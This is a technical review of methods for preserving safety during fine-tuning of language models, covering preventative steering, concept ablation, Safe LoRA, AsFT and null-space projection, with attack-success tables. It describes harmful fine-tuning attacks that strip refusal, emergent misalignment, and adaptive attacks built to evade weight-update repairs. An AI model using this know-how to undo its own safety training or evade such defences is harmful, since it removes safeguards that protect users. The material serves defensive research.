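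One coordinate therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned without steering but deleted the part of the training signal that lay along the evil vector, at every layer. The evil score was 89.6, against 90.0 without the deletion, so the model must have learned the trait through other directions. Forcing that part of the signal to point away from evil cut the score to 0.5. Because the deletion failed, penalties that only block movement along one direction may also fail, although refusal may behave differently from evil.

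### Effects on traits and capability

Chen and colleagues' original experiments used training data that elicits evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Preventative steering suppressed these traits and largely preserved accuracy on the MMLU multiple-choice exam. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tried a more ordinary task, teaching Qwen2.5 7B Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, with 20 question-and-answer versions of each. Learning unfamiliar facts can also make a model more likely to hallucinate.

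Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. Preventative steering with a hallucination vector returned hallucination to its original level, and the model still got 79% of the facts right. Inference-time steering, which subtracts the vector from the fine-tuned model's hidden states whenever it answers, reduced hallucination by the same amount but left fact accuracy at 37%. It also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering did not.

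The 14-point loss on the task still matters, and Grant and colleagues found a larger loss when they rewrote their malicious training answers in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model should still be able to learn. The model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals after plain fine-tuning but only 50.8% after preventative steering at a strength of 2.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested steering with an evil vector during fine-tuning as a defense against emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Across four such datasets, steering reduced misaligned answers from Qwen2.5 7B by an average of 96.6%. On the medical data, the rate fell from 19.8%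 to 0.2%. Steering did not hurt performance on the harmless supervised tasks they tested, which included answering questions in Faroese.

By contrast, adding the evil vector during reinforcement learning stopped a 3B model from improving at grade-school maths. Without the vector, training raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector, accuracy was 66.0% at a strength of 1 and 38.3% at a strength of 5. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and training rewards its successes, so it learns from its own answers. Here it wrote those answers with the vector switched on, which probably left it few good ones to learn from.

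### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), uses projection throughout training to remove the part of each hidden state that lies along the directions of an unwanted concept. In the one-coordinate example, the coordinate is always 0 after the projection, whatever the weights are. Raising its value before the projection cannot make the training answers more probable, so the training loss creates no pressure to raise it. Once the projection stops, the coordinate should be near its original value of 1, although the method does not hold it there.

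The candidate directions come from either principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most, or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that splits hidden states into many candidate concepts. Someone then has to interpret the candidates and choose which to remove.

The main experiment concerned emergent misalignment in a coding model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on insecure code. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, set the results for CAFT beside their own for plain fine-tuning:

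| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Insecure code on held-out coding prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 39.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The training task was writing insecure code, so a high figure in the last column means the model learned the task. CAFT kept about 83% of that learning with PCA and 88% with the SAE. The comparison is a little imprecise because Gilligan-Lee and colleagues seem to have taken the CAFT figures from the original paper instead of running CAFT themselves.

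Some critics of CAFT object that it removes a concept even where the task has a legitimate use for it. They propose leaving the hidden states alone and blocking only the weight changes that would make the model newly reliant on the concept. With this method, the model gave no misaligned answers and scored 92.3% on the task.

Ablating a subspace during training can prevent the model from learning the fine-tuning task. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on bad advice in one narrow field while projecting a small persona subspace out of its hidden states. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the model did not learn the narrow task at all. That may be unavoidable here, since giving reckless advice in one field is arguably part of the persona that the projection removed.

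A fairer test is to train a model on a wanted and an unwanted trait together. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this in nine set-ups. In one, the training answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn only the French. On average, preventative steering had one of the best trade-offs among existing methods and CAFT did worse, but the results varied a lot between set-ups.

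### The November 2026 audit

None of these experiments measured whether the finished model still refused harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, using sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that elicits the trait while adding the vector at one layer, with strengths from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The table gives attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the judged strength of the trait at the highest setting. Without steering, trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

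| Model | Vector | Attack success, strength 0 | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

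The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in attack success came at strengths of 1.25 or less, where trait scores were still above 96%. This is possibly because models often avoid making things up by declining to answer, so moving the weights away from hallucination may also move them towards refusal. Tang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain in safety could be a general reluctance to answer.

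The starting point also matters, because at strength 0, which is plain fine-tuning, the hallucination data alone seems to have badly damaged refusal. Steering may mostly have prevented that damage, but not all of it, since both Qwen models still complied with a quarter or more of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of short test questions.

The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and they were inconsistent across benchmarks. On Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench did not change and the score on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%.

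The usual quality checks would not have revealed any of this. The coherence of the answers stayed flat or rose slightly in every series of runs, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within a series.

### Whether suppressing a trait can weaken refusal

Preventative steering may also change a hidden state's projection onto the refusal direction when the trait vector overlaps with that direction. Suppose the refusal direction is again (0.6, 0.8) and the trait vector is (1, 0). If preventative steering leads the weights to shift a harmful prompt's hidden state by −2 along the trait vector, its projection onto the refusal direction falls by 1.2. If the trait vector is (−1, 0) instead, a shift of −2 along it raises the projection by 1.2.

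Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found such overlaps in real models. They added vectors for various behaviours at inference time, without fine-tuning, and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. In five of six models, the vectors' cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in their effect on one type of jailbreak. Sycophancy vectors tended to point against the refusal direction and make jailbreaks easier. However, removing the overlapping part of each vector reduced its effect by only about 15% to 25% in those five models, so most of the effect comes from something else.

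If sycophancy opposes refusal, suppressing it during training should strengthen refusal, but the audit only partly supports this. The rise of less than four points on Llama may well be noise, since each setting had a single run, but the 17-point rise on XSTest is harder to dismiss. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the geometric prediction, as it found that similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models. Suppressing a trait can therefore probably weaken refusal in some models, and developers need to test the finished model on several benchmarks to find out whether it has.

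### Naming the trait beforehand

ProCon protects a safeguard the model already has, so developers do not need to know how the training data might damage it. Preventative steering and CAFT target the damage itself, so developers must name the unwanted trait before training starts. That trait could be compliance with harmful requests, and a related technique ablates the refusal direction during training to strengthen refusal. However, most work on preventative steering and CAFT has concerned other traits.

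When Chen and Arditi added a vector as a precaution while training on harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell to almost zero and MMLU accuracy barely changed. This helps only with traits that developers anticipate. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that emergent misalignment came as a surprise, so nobody would have had a vector ready for it. In the audit, the data that harmed refusal most was meant to teach hallucination, and a developer who looked only at the trait in the dataset's name would have had no reason to expect that harm.

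## Projecting weight updates onto the alignment direction

Other methods compare the weight update with the change that alignment training made to the same weights, then keep the part along that direction and suppress the rest. Safe LoRA does this once, after fine-tuning, and AsFT does it with a penalty during training.

### Where the alignment direction comes from

For a given weight matrix, the alignment direction is

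$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) computes V separately for every matrix that LoRA adapts. The unaligned model is normally the base model, before instruction and safety training. Developers of open models often publish it alongside the chat model, as Meta did with Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's requires no harmful prompts, safety examples or further training.

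The disadvantage of V is that it contains every difference between the two models, including how they hold a conversation and follow instructions. One can instead fine-tune the aligned model on a few harmful examples to get an unaligned model that differs mainly in refusal. Hsu and colleagues tried this too, and the repaired models were about equally safe whichever unaligned model they used.

Projecting weight updates onto the alignment direction V leaves movement along V free and restricts everything else, whereas ProCon, a refusal-direction penalty, restricts movement along one direction per layer and leaves the thousands of others free. The assumption is that alignment training moved the weights through a region where the model is safe, so further movement along the same line should be safe too. The risk is that a customer's task may need changes unrelated to V.

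### How Safe LoRA filters an update

V could serve as a single direction if one reads all its entries as one long vector. Safe LoRA instead uses the columns of V, which span the output directions that alignment training changed. The textbook projection onto them is

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

and the repaired update is ĈΔW. This formula has an awkward property. If V is square and invertible, its columns span the whole space, Ĉ is the identity matrix, and the projection changes nothing. The attention matrices of Llama 2 7B are square, so the exact version can only have an effect if V is not fully invertible or if rounding errors spoil the inverse.

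Hsu and colleagues also propose an approximation that is about 250 times faster to compute and did slightly better in their tests:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

The denominator is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C is a filter more than a projection, because it scales each output direction according to how strongly V uses it. Suppose the aligned and unaligned weights differ by

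$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.3 \\ -0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

V has norm 1, and C is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.1, so filtering keeps 90% of the first row of any update and 10% of the second. For example, two LoRA updates might be zero except in their first columns, which are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Filtering changes (3, 1) to (2.7, 0.1), which has 85% of the original length, and (1, 3) to (0.9, 0.3), which has 30%.

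Filtering every matrix could destroy much of what the customer paid for, so Safe LoRA first tests how much the filter would change each update's direction. It replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the cosine similarity between them is below a threshold τ:

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\, C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The similarity is 0.96 for (3, 1) and 0.60 for (1, 3). At τ = 0.7, Safe LoRA leaves the first update unchanged and filters the second. At τ = 1, it filters almost every update.

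The test ignores the sign of the update. An update of −V would turn the aligned weights back into the unaligned ones, which is about the worst thing fine-tuning could do to refusal, yet in the example it passes with a similarity of 0.96. The method therefore depends on harmful fine-tuning not reversing the weight changes made by alignment training, and nothing in the formula prevents that reversal.

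The approximation also depends on the size of V. Doubling every entry of V doubles C but would leave a true projection unchanged. This may help explain why an unaligned model made by harmful fine-tuning worked as well as the base model for computing V. With that unaligned model, V is the harmful update with its sign reversed, so a true projection would preserve the directions that had removed refusal. But if the harmful fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, V is small, and applying C shrinks any update to almost nothing.

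### Results from 2024

Safe LoRA's original tests used Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Gemma model. These models are long superseded, but the tests made the alignment direction a standard target for later defences. The table shows attack success and a task score for the aligned model before fine-tuning, after plain LoRA fine-tuning, and after Safe LoRA. For the dialogue task, the score measures how much the model's summaries overlap with human ones. In the other rows, it is a judge's rating of general conversation from 1 to 10.

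| Model and data | Attack success: aligned / LoRA / Safe LoRA | Task score: aligned / LoRA / Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% / 95.8% / 3.0% | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 7.3% / 94.9% / 6.4% | 5.18 / 5.85 / 5.05 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca (harmless) | 3.0% / 86.7% / 6.7% | 6.31 / 5.06 / 5.62 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples | 3.0% / 45.5% / 8.8% | 34.0% / 50.7% / 49.8% |
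| Gemma, same mixture | 2.1% / 93.3% / 32.4% | 32.4% / 50.0% / 46.5% |

The dialogue result on Llama 2 is the most useful for a provider. With τ at 0.35, Safe LoRA filtered only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, which removed most of the harm and kept about 95% of the task gain. Safe LoRA had to filter about 35% of Llama 3's matrices for a comparable balance. Gemma kept about 80% of its task gain but still answered a third of the harmful prompts.

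In the first two rows, Hsu and colleagues filtered every matrix, and the repaired models scored almost the same as the original aligned models. Even Llama 3's conversation score, which plain fine-tuning had raised from 5.18 to 5.85, fell back to 5.05. These results are consistent with the filter removing harmful changes, but also with it removing nearly all changes.

### Pruning or merging the flagged matrices

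When a matrix fails the test, some methods delete its update or blend it with another instead of filtering it. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (SPLoRA; Ao, Dong et al., 2025) deletes the updates for the ten LoRA layers that the projection would change most. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) blends the update with the corresponding one from a second LoRA adapter, trained on harmful prompts with safe answers. On Llama models, the blend is 80% task adapter and 20% safety adapter.

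SPLoRA deletes flagged updates, but Ao and colleagues also tried replacing them with their projections. On Llama 2 7B, after fine-tuning on dialogues mixed with 100 harmful examples, attack success was 6.7% with replacement and 6.9% with deletion, compared with 25.3% for plain LoRA. The summary scores were 31.1%, 30.9% and 31.0%, respectively. Replacement and deletion also gave similar results on two other Llama models. If deleting an update works about as well as projecting it, the part that the projection keeps may not matter much.

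Some of SPLoRA's numbers seem questionable. Its average harmfulness rating after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 0.79, but the scale starts at 1. Attack success was also slightly higher after deleting 20 layers than after deleting ten (8.6% vs. 6.9%), although removing more of the update should bring the model closer to the aligned one.

SafeMERGE uses the alignment direction only to choose which updates to repair, and repairs them with the safety adapter. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of one set of harmful prompts. Merging reduced this to 8.8%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The aligned model's unsafe rate was 11.3%, so the safety adapter must have added some safety as well as restoring what was lost. All of SafeMERGE's training tasks were harmless, so these results are weak evidence about harmful fine-tuning.

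The two methods also measure disagreement differently. Djuhera and colleagues use cosine similarity, as Safe LoRA does, arguing that a large update may still be safe. When they used Euclidean distance instead, maths accuracy on Llama 3.1 fell to 42.1%, below even the aligned model's 73.8%. Ao and colleagues argue that cosine similarity distinguishes poorly between very long vectors, so they use their own distance score. As they define it, the score subtracts one constant from the Euclidean distance and multiplies the result by another, so it ranks the layers exactly as Euclidean distance would. The score works for them, possibly because deleting a large update is fairly safe.

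*CSULoRA* (2026) leaves the part of an update inside the alignment subspace unchanged and gradually shrinks the other parts, rather than keeping or discarding the whole update. It shrinks parts most when they are large relative to the aligned part.

### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

A repair after training may remove changes that the model has come to rely on. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, a method they first released in 2025, apply the constraint while the model is still learning, so that it can look for a solution within the limits. They split each update into a part that agrees with the alignment direction and a remainder, and penalise the squared size of the remainder:

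$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W\rVert^2$$

With the filter from the earlier example, I − C keeps 10% of the first row and 90% of the second. The update (3, 1) leaves a remainder of (0.3, 0.9) and a penalty of 0.9, before multiplication by λ. The update (1, 3) leaves (0.1, 2.7) and a penalty of 7.3. An ordinary penalty on size would be the same for both updates, because each has a squared length of 10.

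Yang and colleagues motivate the projection with a picture of weight space they call the narrow safety basin. Earlier work had found that a model stays safe if its weights move a moderate distance in random directions, but abruptly becomes unsafe beyond that distance. Yang and colleagues moved the weights along the alignment direction and along a harmful direction, obtained by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and measured how far they could move in each before safety broke down. For Llama 2, the distance was 0.129 along the alignment direction and 0.010 along the harmful one, a ratio of 13. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen2 and 67 for Gemma 2. They conclude that safe models occupy a corridor that is long in the alignment direction and narrow at right angles to it.

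The measurements support only part of that conclusion. They show that the basin is narrow along the harmful direction, but not that it is narrow along every direction the penalty restricts. A direction obtained by training a model to be harmful will naturally damage safety quickly, but it is one of billions at right angles to V. Almost all random directions are also at right angles to V, and the earlier work found that models tolerate movement along those fairly well.

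AsFT did well in Yang and colleagues' own tests. They replaced 10% of 1,000 news classification examples with harmful ones, then fine-tuned four models on the mixture with LoRA.

| Model | Harmful score, plain | Harmful score, AsFT | Task accuracy, plain | Task accuracy, AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 17.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.6% | 15.2% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.2% | 5.2% | 90.3% | 87.9% |
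| Gemma 2 9B | 32.0% | 6.0% | 88.3% | 86.6% |

On Llama 2, AsFT kept the harmful score between 1.6% and 6.8% as the share of harmful data rose from zero to 20%, while plain fine-tuning reached 46.8%. On GSM8K, a harder task, with the same 10% of harmful data, AsFT lowered the harmful score from 56.0% to 14.4% and raised accuracy from 23.8% to 26.0%. Any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked, but accuracy fell above 10. In the paper's tests, AsFT was safer on average than Safe LoRA and learned the task better.

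Yang and colleagues offer a version for developers without a base model, which uses harmful data to find a harmful direction and steers the update away from it. Averaged over five dataset sizes, this version reduced the harmful score on Llama 2 from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the standard version reduced it to 3.2%.

### What near-orthogonality shows

The main evidence that harmful updates deviate from the alignment direction comes from cosine similarities. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples and compared the resulting updates with the alignment direction. They found an average cosine similarity of 0.00063, which means the updates were almost exactly orthogonal to the alignment direction. They report 0.0085 for random directions and interpret the lower figure for harmful updates as a sign that the alignment direction encodes safety.

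However, two unrelated directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal. With n dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in either direction from zero. This is 0.1 for 100 dimensions. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries, which gives 1/4,096, or about 0.00024. The cosine for harmful updates is therefore about 2.6 times the level expected by chance in one matrix, and if anything indicates slightly more overlap with the alignment direction than an unrelated update would have. Over all the weights of the model, the chance level would be lower still.

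The figure for random directions is the stranger of the two, because a typical cosine of 0.0085 corresponds to a space of only about 14,000 dimensions. It also varies only between 0.00848 and 0.00849 across six rows, whereas individual random directions would give scattered values on both sides of zero. Each figure may be an average over many matrices, or the random directions may not have been random in the relevant sense, and in either case they are a doubtful baseline for comparison.

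Harmless fine-tuning would be a better baseline. Yang and colleagues also computed update directions from benign data, but reported no cosines for them. If those updates are just as orthogonal to V, as the arithmetic suggests they probably are, then orthogonality cannot distinguish a harmful update from a useful one. Hsu and colleagues did compare datasets, scoring the similarity between each update and its filtered version. On Llama 2, the score was 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for dialogues with some harmful examples and 0.45 for purely harmful data. But the score falls as the difference between the two versions grows, so a larger update can score lower even if its direction is the same. The scores therefore don't show whether harmful updates differ in direction or only in size.

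The same problem affects AsFT's main ablation. When Yang and colleagues penalised the part of the update along the alignment direction instead of the remainder, the harmful score stayed high at every λ. If the alignment direction is a single direction and the cosine is 0.00063, this is not strong evidence for the basin, because the result would be the same even if only the size of the update mattered. The part along the alignment direction would contain less than a millionth of the update's squared length, so penalising it would be almost the same as having no penalty, while penalising the remainder would be almost the same as penalising the whole update.

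It is not entirely clear that AsFT uses a single direction, because its projection formula is the same as Safe LoRA's exact one. If V were square and invertible, that formula would make the remainder zero and the penalty would do nothing, but the results show that the penalty has an effect. A filter like Safe LoRA's approximation would fall between a single direction and the exact projection. A penalty on the size of the whole update, tuned to the same strength, would show how much the direction contributes, but the ablation did not include one.

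### The size-matched shrinkage control

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for projection after training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmful examples and then repaired the updates with a method modelled on Safe LoRA, using the published base model to compute V. Their main filter divides VVᵀ by the square of V's largest singular value, so the strongest output direction passes through unchanged. This rescaling changes how much of the update remains but does not affect the cosine test.

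For the control, they scaled each original update to the same norm as the filtered one. In the earlier example, filtering turns (1, 3) into (0.9, 0.3), while shrinking it to the same norm gives (0.3, 0.9). Both have 30% of the original norm, but only the filtered version has changed direction. If the alignment direction contains useful information about safety, filtering should restore more refusal than shrinking does.

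They also tried projecting the update onto a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. This control is looser because it kept 42% to 46% of the update's norm, far more than the alignment filter kept at its strictest.

The updates came from four versions of the attack. Two used ordinary harmful fine-tuning. The first applied LoRA to all seven types of weight matrix for five epochs, and the second applied it only to the attention matrices for three epochs. The other two versions were adaptive. The spread attack added a loss term that distributed the update evenly over all 16 directions its rank allowed. The trimmed attack periodically deleted the update's two strongest directions during training.

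The table shows the share of harmful prompts the model refused after the attack. Before the attack, it refused 92% to 96%. Each range covers three training runs, or two for the trimmed attack.

| Repair | Norm left | Ordinary, all matrices | Ordinary, attention only | Spread | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2–6% |
| Projection, τ = 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% | 2–6% | 82–92% |
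| Projection, τ = 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% | 94–98% | 94–96% |
| Projection, τ = 1 | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Shrinkage to the same size | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% | 92–94% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% | 94–96% |

Projection clearly did better than shrinkage against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. In both cases, the worst projected run refused more than the best shrunken one, although the test had only 50 prompts per run. The alignment direction therefore carries some information about which changes are harmful, at least for this model. But shrinkage, which ignores direction, still restored much of the refusal that projection did.

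Projection and shrinkage gave the same results against the adaptive attacks. On the spread attack, both left 8% of the update's norm and restored refusal to 94–98%. The random subspace matched them only on the trimmed attack. It did worse on the spread attack, but it also left about five times as much of the update in place.

Refusal recovered almost completely in these ties, so they don't show that an adaptive attacker can defeat projection. Lee and colleagues designed both attacks to defeat a different repair, which removes the two strongest directions of an update, and neither attack takes V into account. The ties also don't show whether direction matters in these cases, because the tied repairs both restored refusal to about the original model's level, which left no room for one to do better.

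The adaptive attacks were probably easy to repair because their weight updates were small. The average norm of an update was about 0.23 for these attacks, compared with about 0.61 for the ordinary attack on all matrices. Cutting the spread update to 8% leaves a norm of about 0.02, whereas the ordinary update still has a norm of at least 0.05 after the same repair. Removing a little over half of the trimmed attack's norm at random was enough to repair it.

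### The cost to task learning

At its strictest setting, projection removed between 83% and 92% of each update's norm. Lee and colleagues tested it only on updates from purely harmful data and reported no task scores for this repair. Projection would also remove most of a customer's legitimate changes, unless they lay along the strongest output directions of V. Accuracy might fall less than the norm, because a small weight change is sometimes enough for a model to give the right answer. But a task that needs substantial weight changes, such as learning new facts, would probably suffer.

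Milder settings keep more of the update, but they protected this model poorly. At τ = 0.5 the model refused almost nothing after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and at τ = 0.7 it refused only 6% to 12% of prompts after the attention-only version. Safe LoRA did better in its own test on Llama 2, where filtering 7 of 64 matrices was enough. That test used a different model and data that was only about 9% harmful, so the update may have needed less repair. Hsu and colleagues filtered 18 matrices when the harmful share was 30% and 34 when it was 50%.

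The more relevant experiment for a provider would apply both repairs to a model fine-tuned on mostly legitimate data, adjust them until they restore the same amount of refusal, and compare task accuracy. Projection should give higher accuracy if the alignment direction separates harmful changes from useful ones. If accuracy is equal, the provider might as well multiply the update by a small number, which requires no base model and almost no computation.

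## Removing the part of an update that affects harmful prompts

Safe LoRA and AsFT need no harmful prompts. Other methods record the inputs that harmful prompts produce at each layer, then remove the part of a weight update that would act on those inputs. SaLoRA, GuardSpace and CWAC do this with a filter they compute once, before training. SafeGrad and SPARD instead use safety examples to correct individual training steps.

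### The null space of harmful prompts

As before, an update ΔW changes a layer's output for an input x by ΔWx. Let X be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that the layer receives for a set of harmful prompts, with one column per token. The layer's output on all these tokens stays the same if

$$\Delta W X = 0$$

Every row of ΔW then has to be at right angles to every recorded input. The vectors that meet this condition form the null space.

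X can have very many columns, so researchers usually work with the covariance matrix C = XXᵀ, whose size depends only on the number of coordinates in an input. C has the same null space as X because, for any vector v, vᵀCv equals the squared length of Xᵀv, which is zero only if v is at right angles to every recorded input.

The eigenvectors of C are directions that C stretches without turning. For a unit eigenvector, the stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is the sum of the squared projections of the recorded inputs onto that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no recorded input has any component there. If the columns of Q̂ are the unit eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, the projector is

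$$P = \hat{Q}\hat{Q}^{\top}$$

and replacing ΔW with ΔWP guarantees that the output on the recorded inputs does not change.

Suppose a layer has two input coordinates and the recorded inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 4). Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

C has an eigenvalue of 25 along (1, 2) and an eigenvalue of 0 along (2, −1), so P keeps only the part of an update along (2, −1). If one row of the update is (5, 0), projection changes it to (4, −2).

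| Input | Change in output before projection | Change in output after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded harmful prompt, (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |
| Harmless prompt, (3, 1) | 15 | 10 |
| Unrecorded harmful prompt, (2, 3) | 10 | 2 |

The model keeps two thirds of what it learned about the harmless prompt. The unrecorded harmful prompt gets most of the protection because its input is similar to the recorded ones, but not all of it because its input isn't a multiple of them.

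Real layers rarely have such an exact null space. In Llama 2 7B, the inputs to an attention layer have 4,096 coordinates, and 520 prompts of ten tokens each supply 5,200 inputs. These could span the whole space, in which case an exact projector would block all learning. In practice, the projector has to include directions in which the harmful inputs are small but not zero. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, found that the singular values of this covariance matrix fall off quickly in Llama 2 7B Chat, so harmful inputs are concentrated in relatively few directions and are close to zero in many others.

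If the projector keeps every direction with an eigenvalue below a threshold τ, the leak on the recorded prompts has a limit:

$$\lVert \Delta W P X\rVert_F^2 \le \tau\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2$$

A low threshold gives better protection but leaves fewer directions for learning the task. The limit also grows with the size of the update, so longer or more aggressive training can have a larger effect on harmful prompts.

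### SaLoRA

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, filter what a LoRA adapter adds to a layer's output instead of what it reads from the input. They run about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and collect the outputs WX of each weight matrix. They then take the 32 strongest singular vectors of these outputs as the columns of a matrix U and insert a fixed filter after the adapter:

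$$I - UU^{\top}$$

If the outputs on harmful prompts lie mainly along (1, 0) and the adapter would add (3, 2), the filter leaves only (0, 2). The output on a recorded harmful prompt can therefore still change, but not along the 32 main directions. Because the filter applies to every input, the adapter cannot add anything along those directions for unrecorded prompts either. Input-side projection removes the whole change, but only for inputs like the recorded ones.

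Li and colleagues developed SaLoRA after testing whether a simple classifier could still use a model's internal features to recognise harmful prompts with safe replies after fine-tuning. They trained the classifier on features from Llama 2 7B Chat before fine-tuning. Its accuracy dropped by more than 10% at each layer after LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, but stayed close to its original level with SaLoRA.

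The table shows the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts after fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 31.7% |

Li and colleagues built the filter from 70% of AdvBench and tested it on the other 30%, which is a fairly easy test. Prompts from one collection tend to resemble each other, so the recorded directions should fit the test prompts well.

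SaLoRA also needs the adapter's starting values to come from the parts of the weights most active on the customer's task. With these values, Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense tests at rank 16, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA, probably because the filter also removes part of the training signal. SaLoRA takes about seven minutes of preparation for a three-hour run.

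### GuardSpace

GuardSpace, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, puts the null-space projector inside the adapter, so that the layer computes

$$(W' + BAP)\,x$$

Training changes A and B while P stays fixed. Whatever values A and B take, the adapter contributes nothing on the recorded prompts, or almost nothing if the null space is approximate.

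To set the adapter's starting values, Zhang and colleagues split each weight matrix into components, rank them by how much they contribute to the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts, and build the adapter from the 128 that contribute least. The frozen matrix W′ is the original W minus the adapter's starting contribution, so adding the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior before training.

They tested the two parts separately on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples:

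| Starting values | Projector | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (LoRA) | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Weakest components | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Weakest components | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The projector provides almost all the safety, while the starting values seem to help mainly with the task. Across this task, sentiment labelling and news classification, GuardSpace's harmful score averaged 2.4%, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 40.5% for LoRA. Its accuracy averaged 69.8%, compared with 67.5% for LoRA. Increasing the harmful share of the GSM8K data from zero to 20% made no clear difference to GuardSpace, whose harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%.

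These results are better evidence than SaLoRA's that the protection extends to unfamiliar prompts, because harmful scores were low whether Zhang and colleagues built the projector from AdvBench, either of two other collections or a mixture. The number of recorded prompts mattered more than their source. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. With too few prompts, the supposed null space probably still contains some common harmful inputs.

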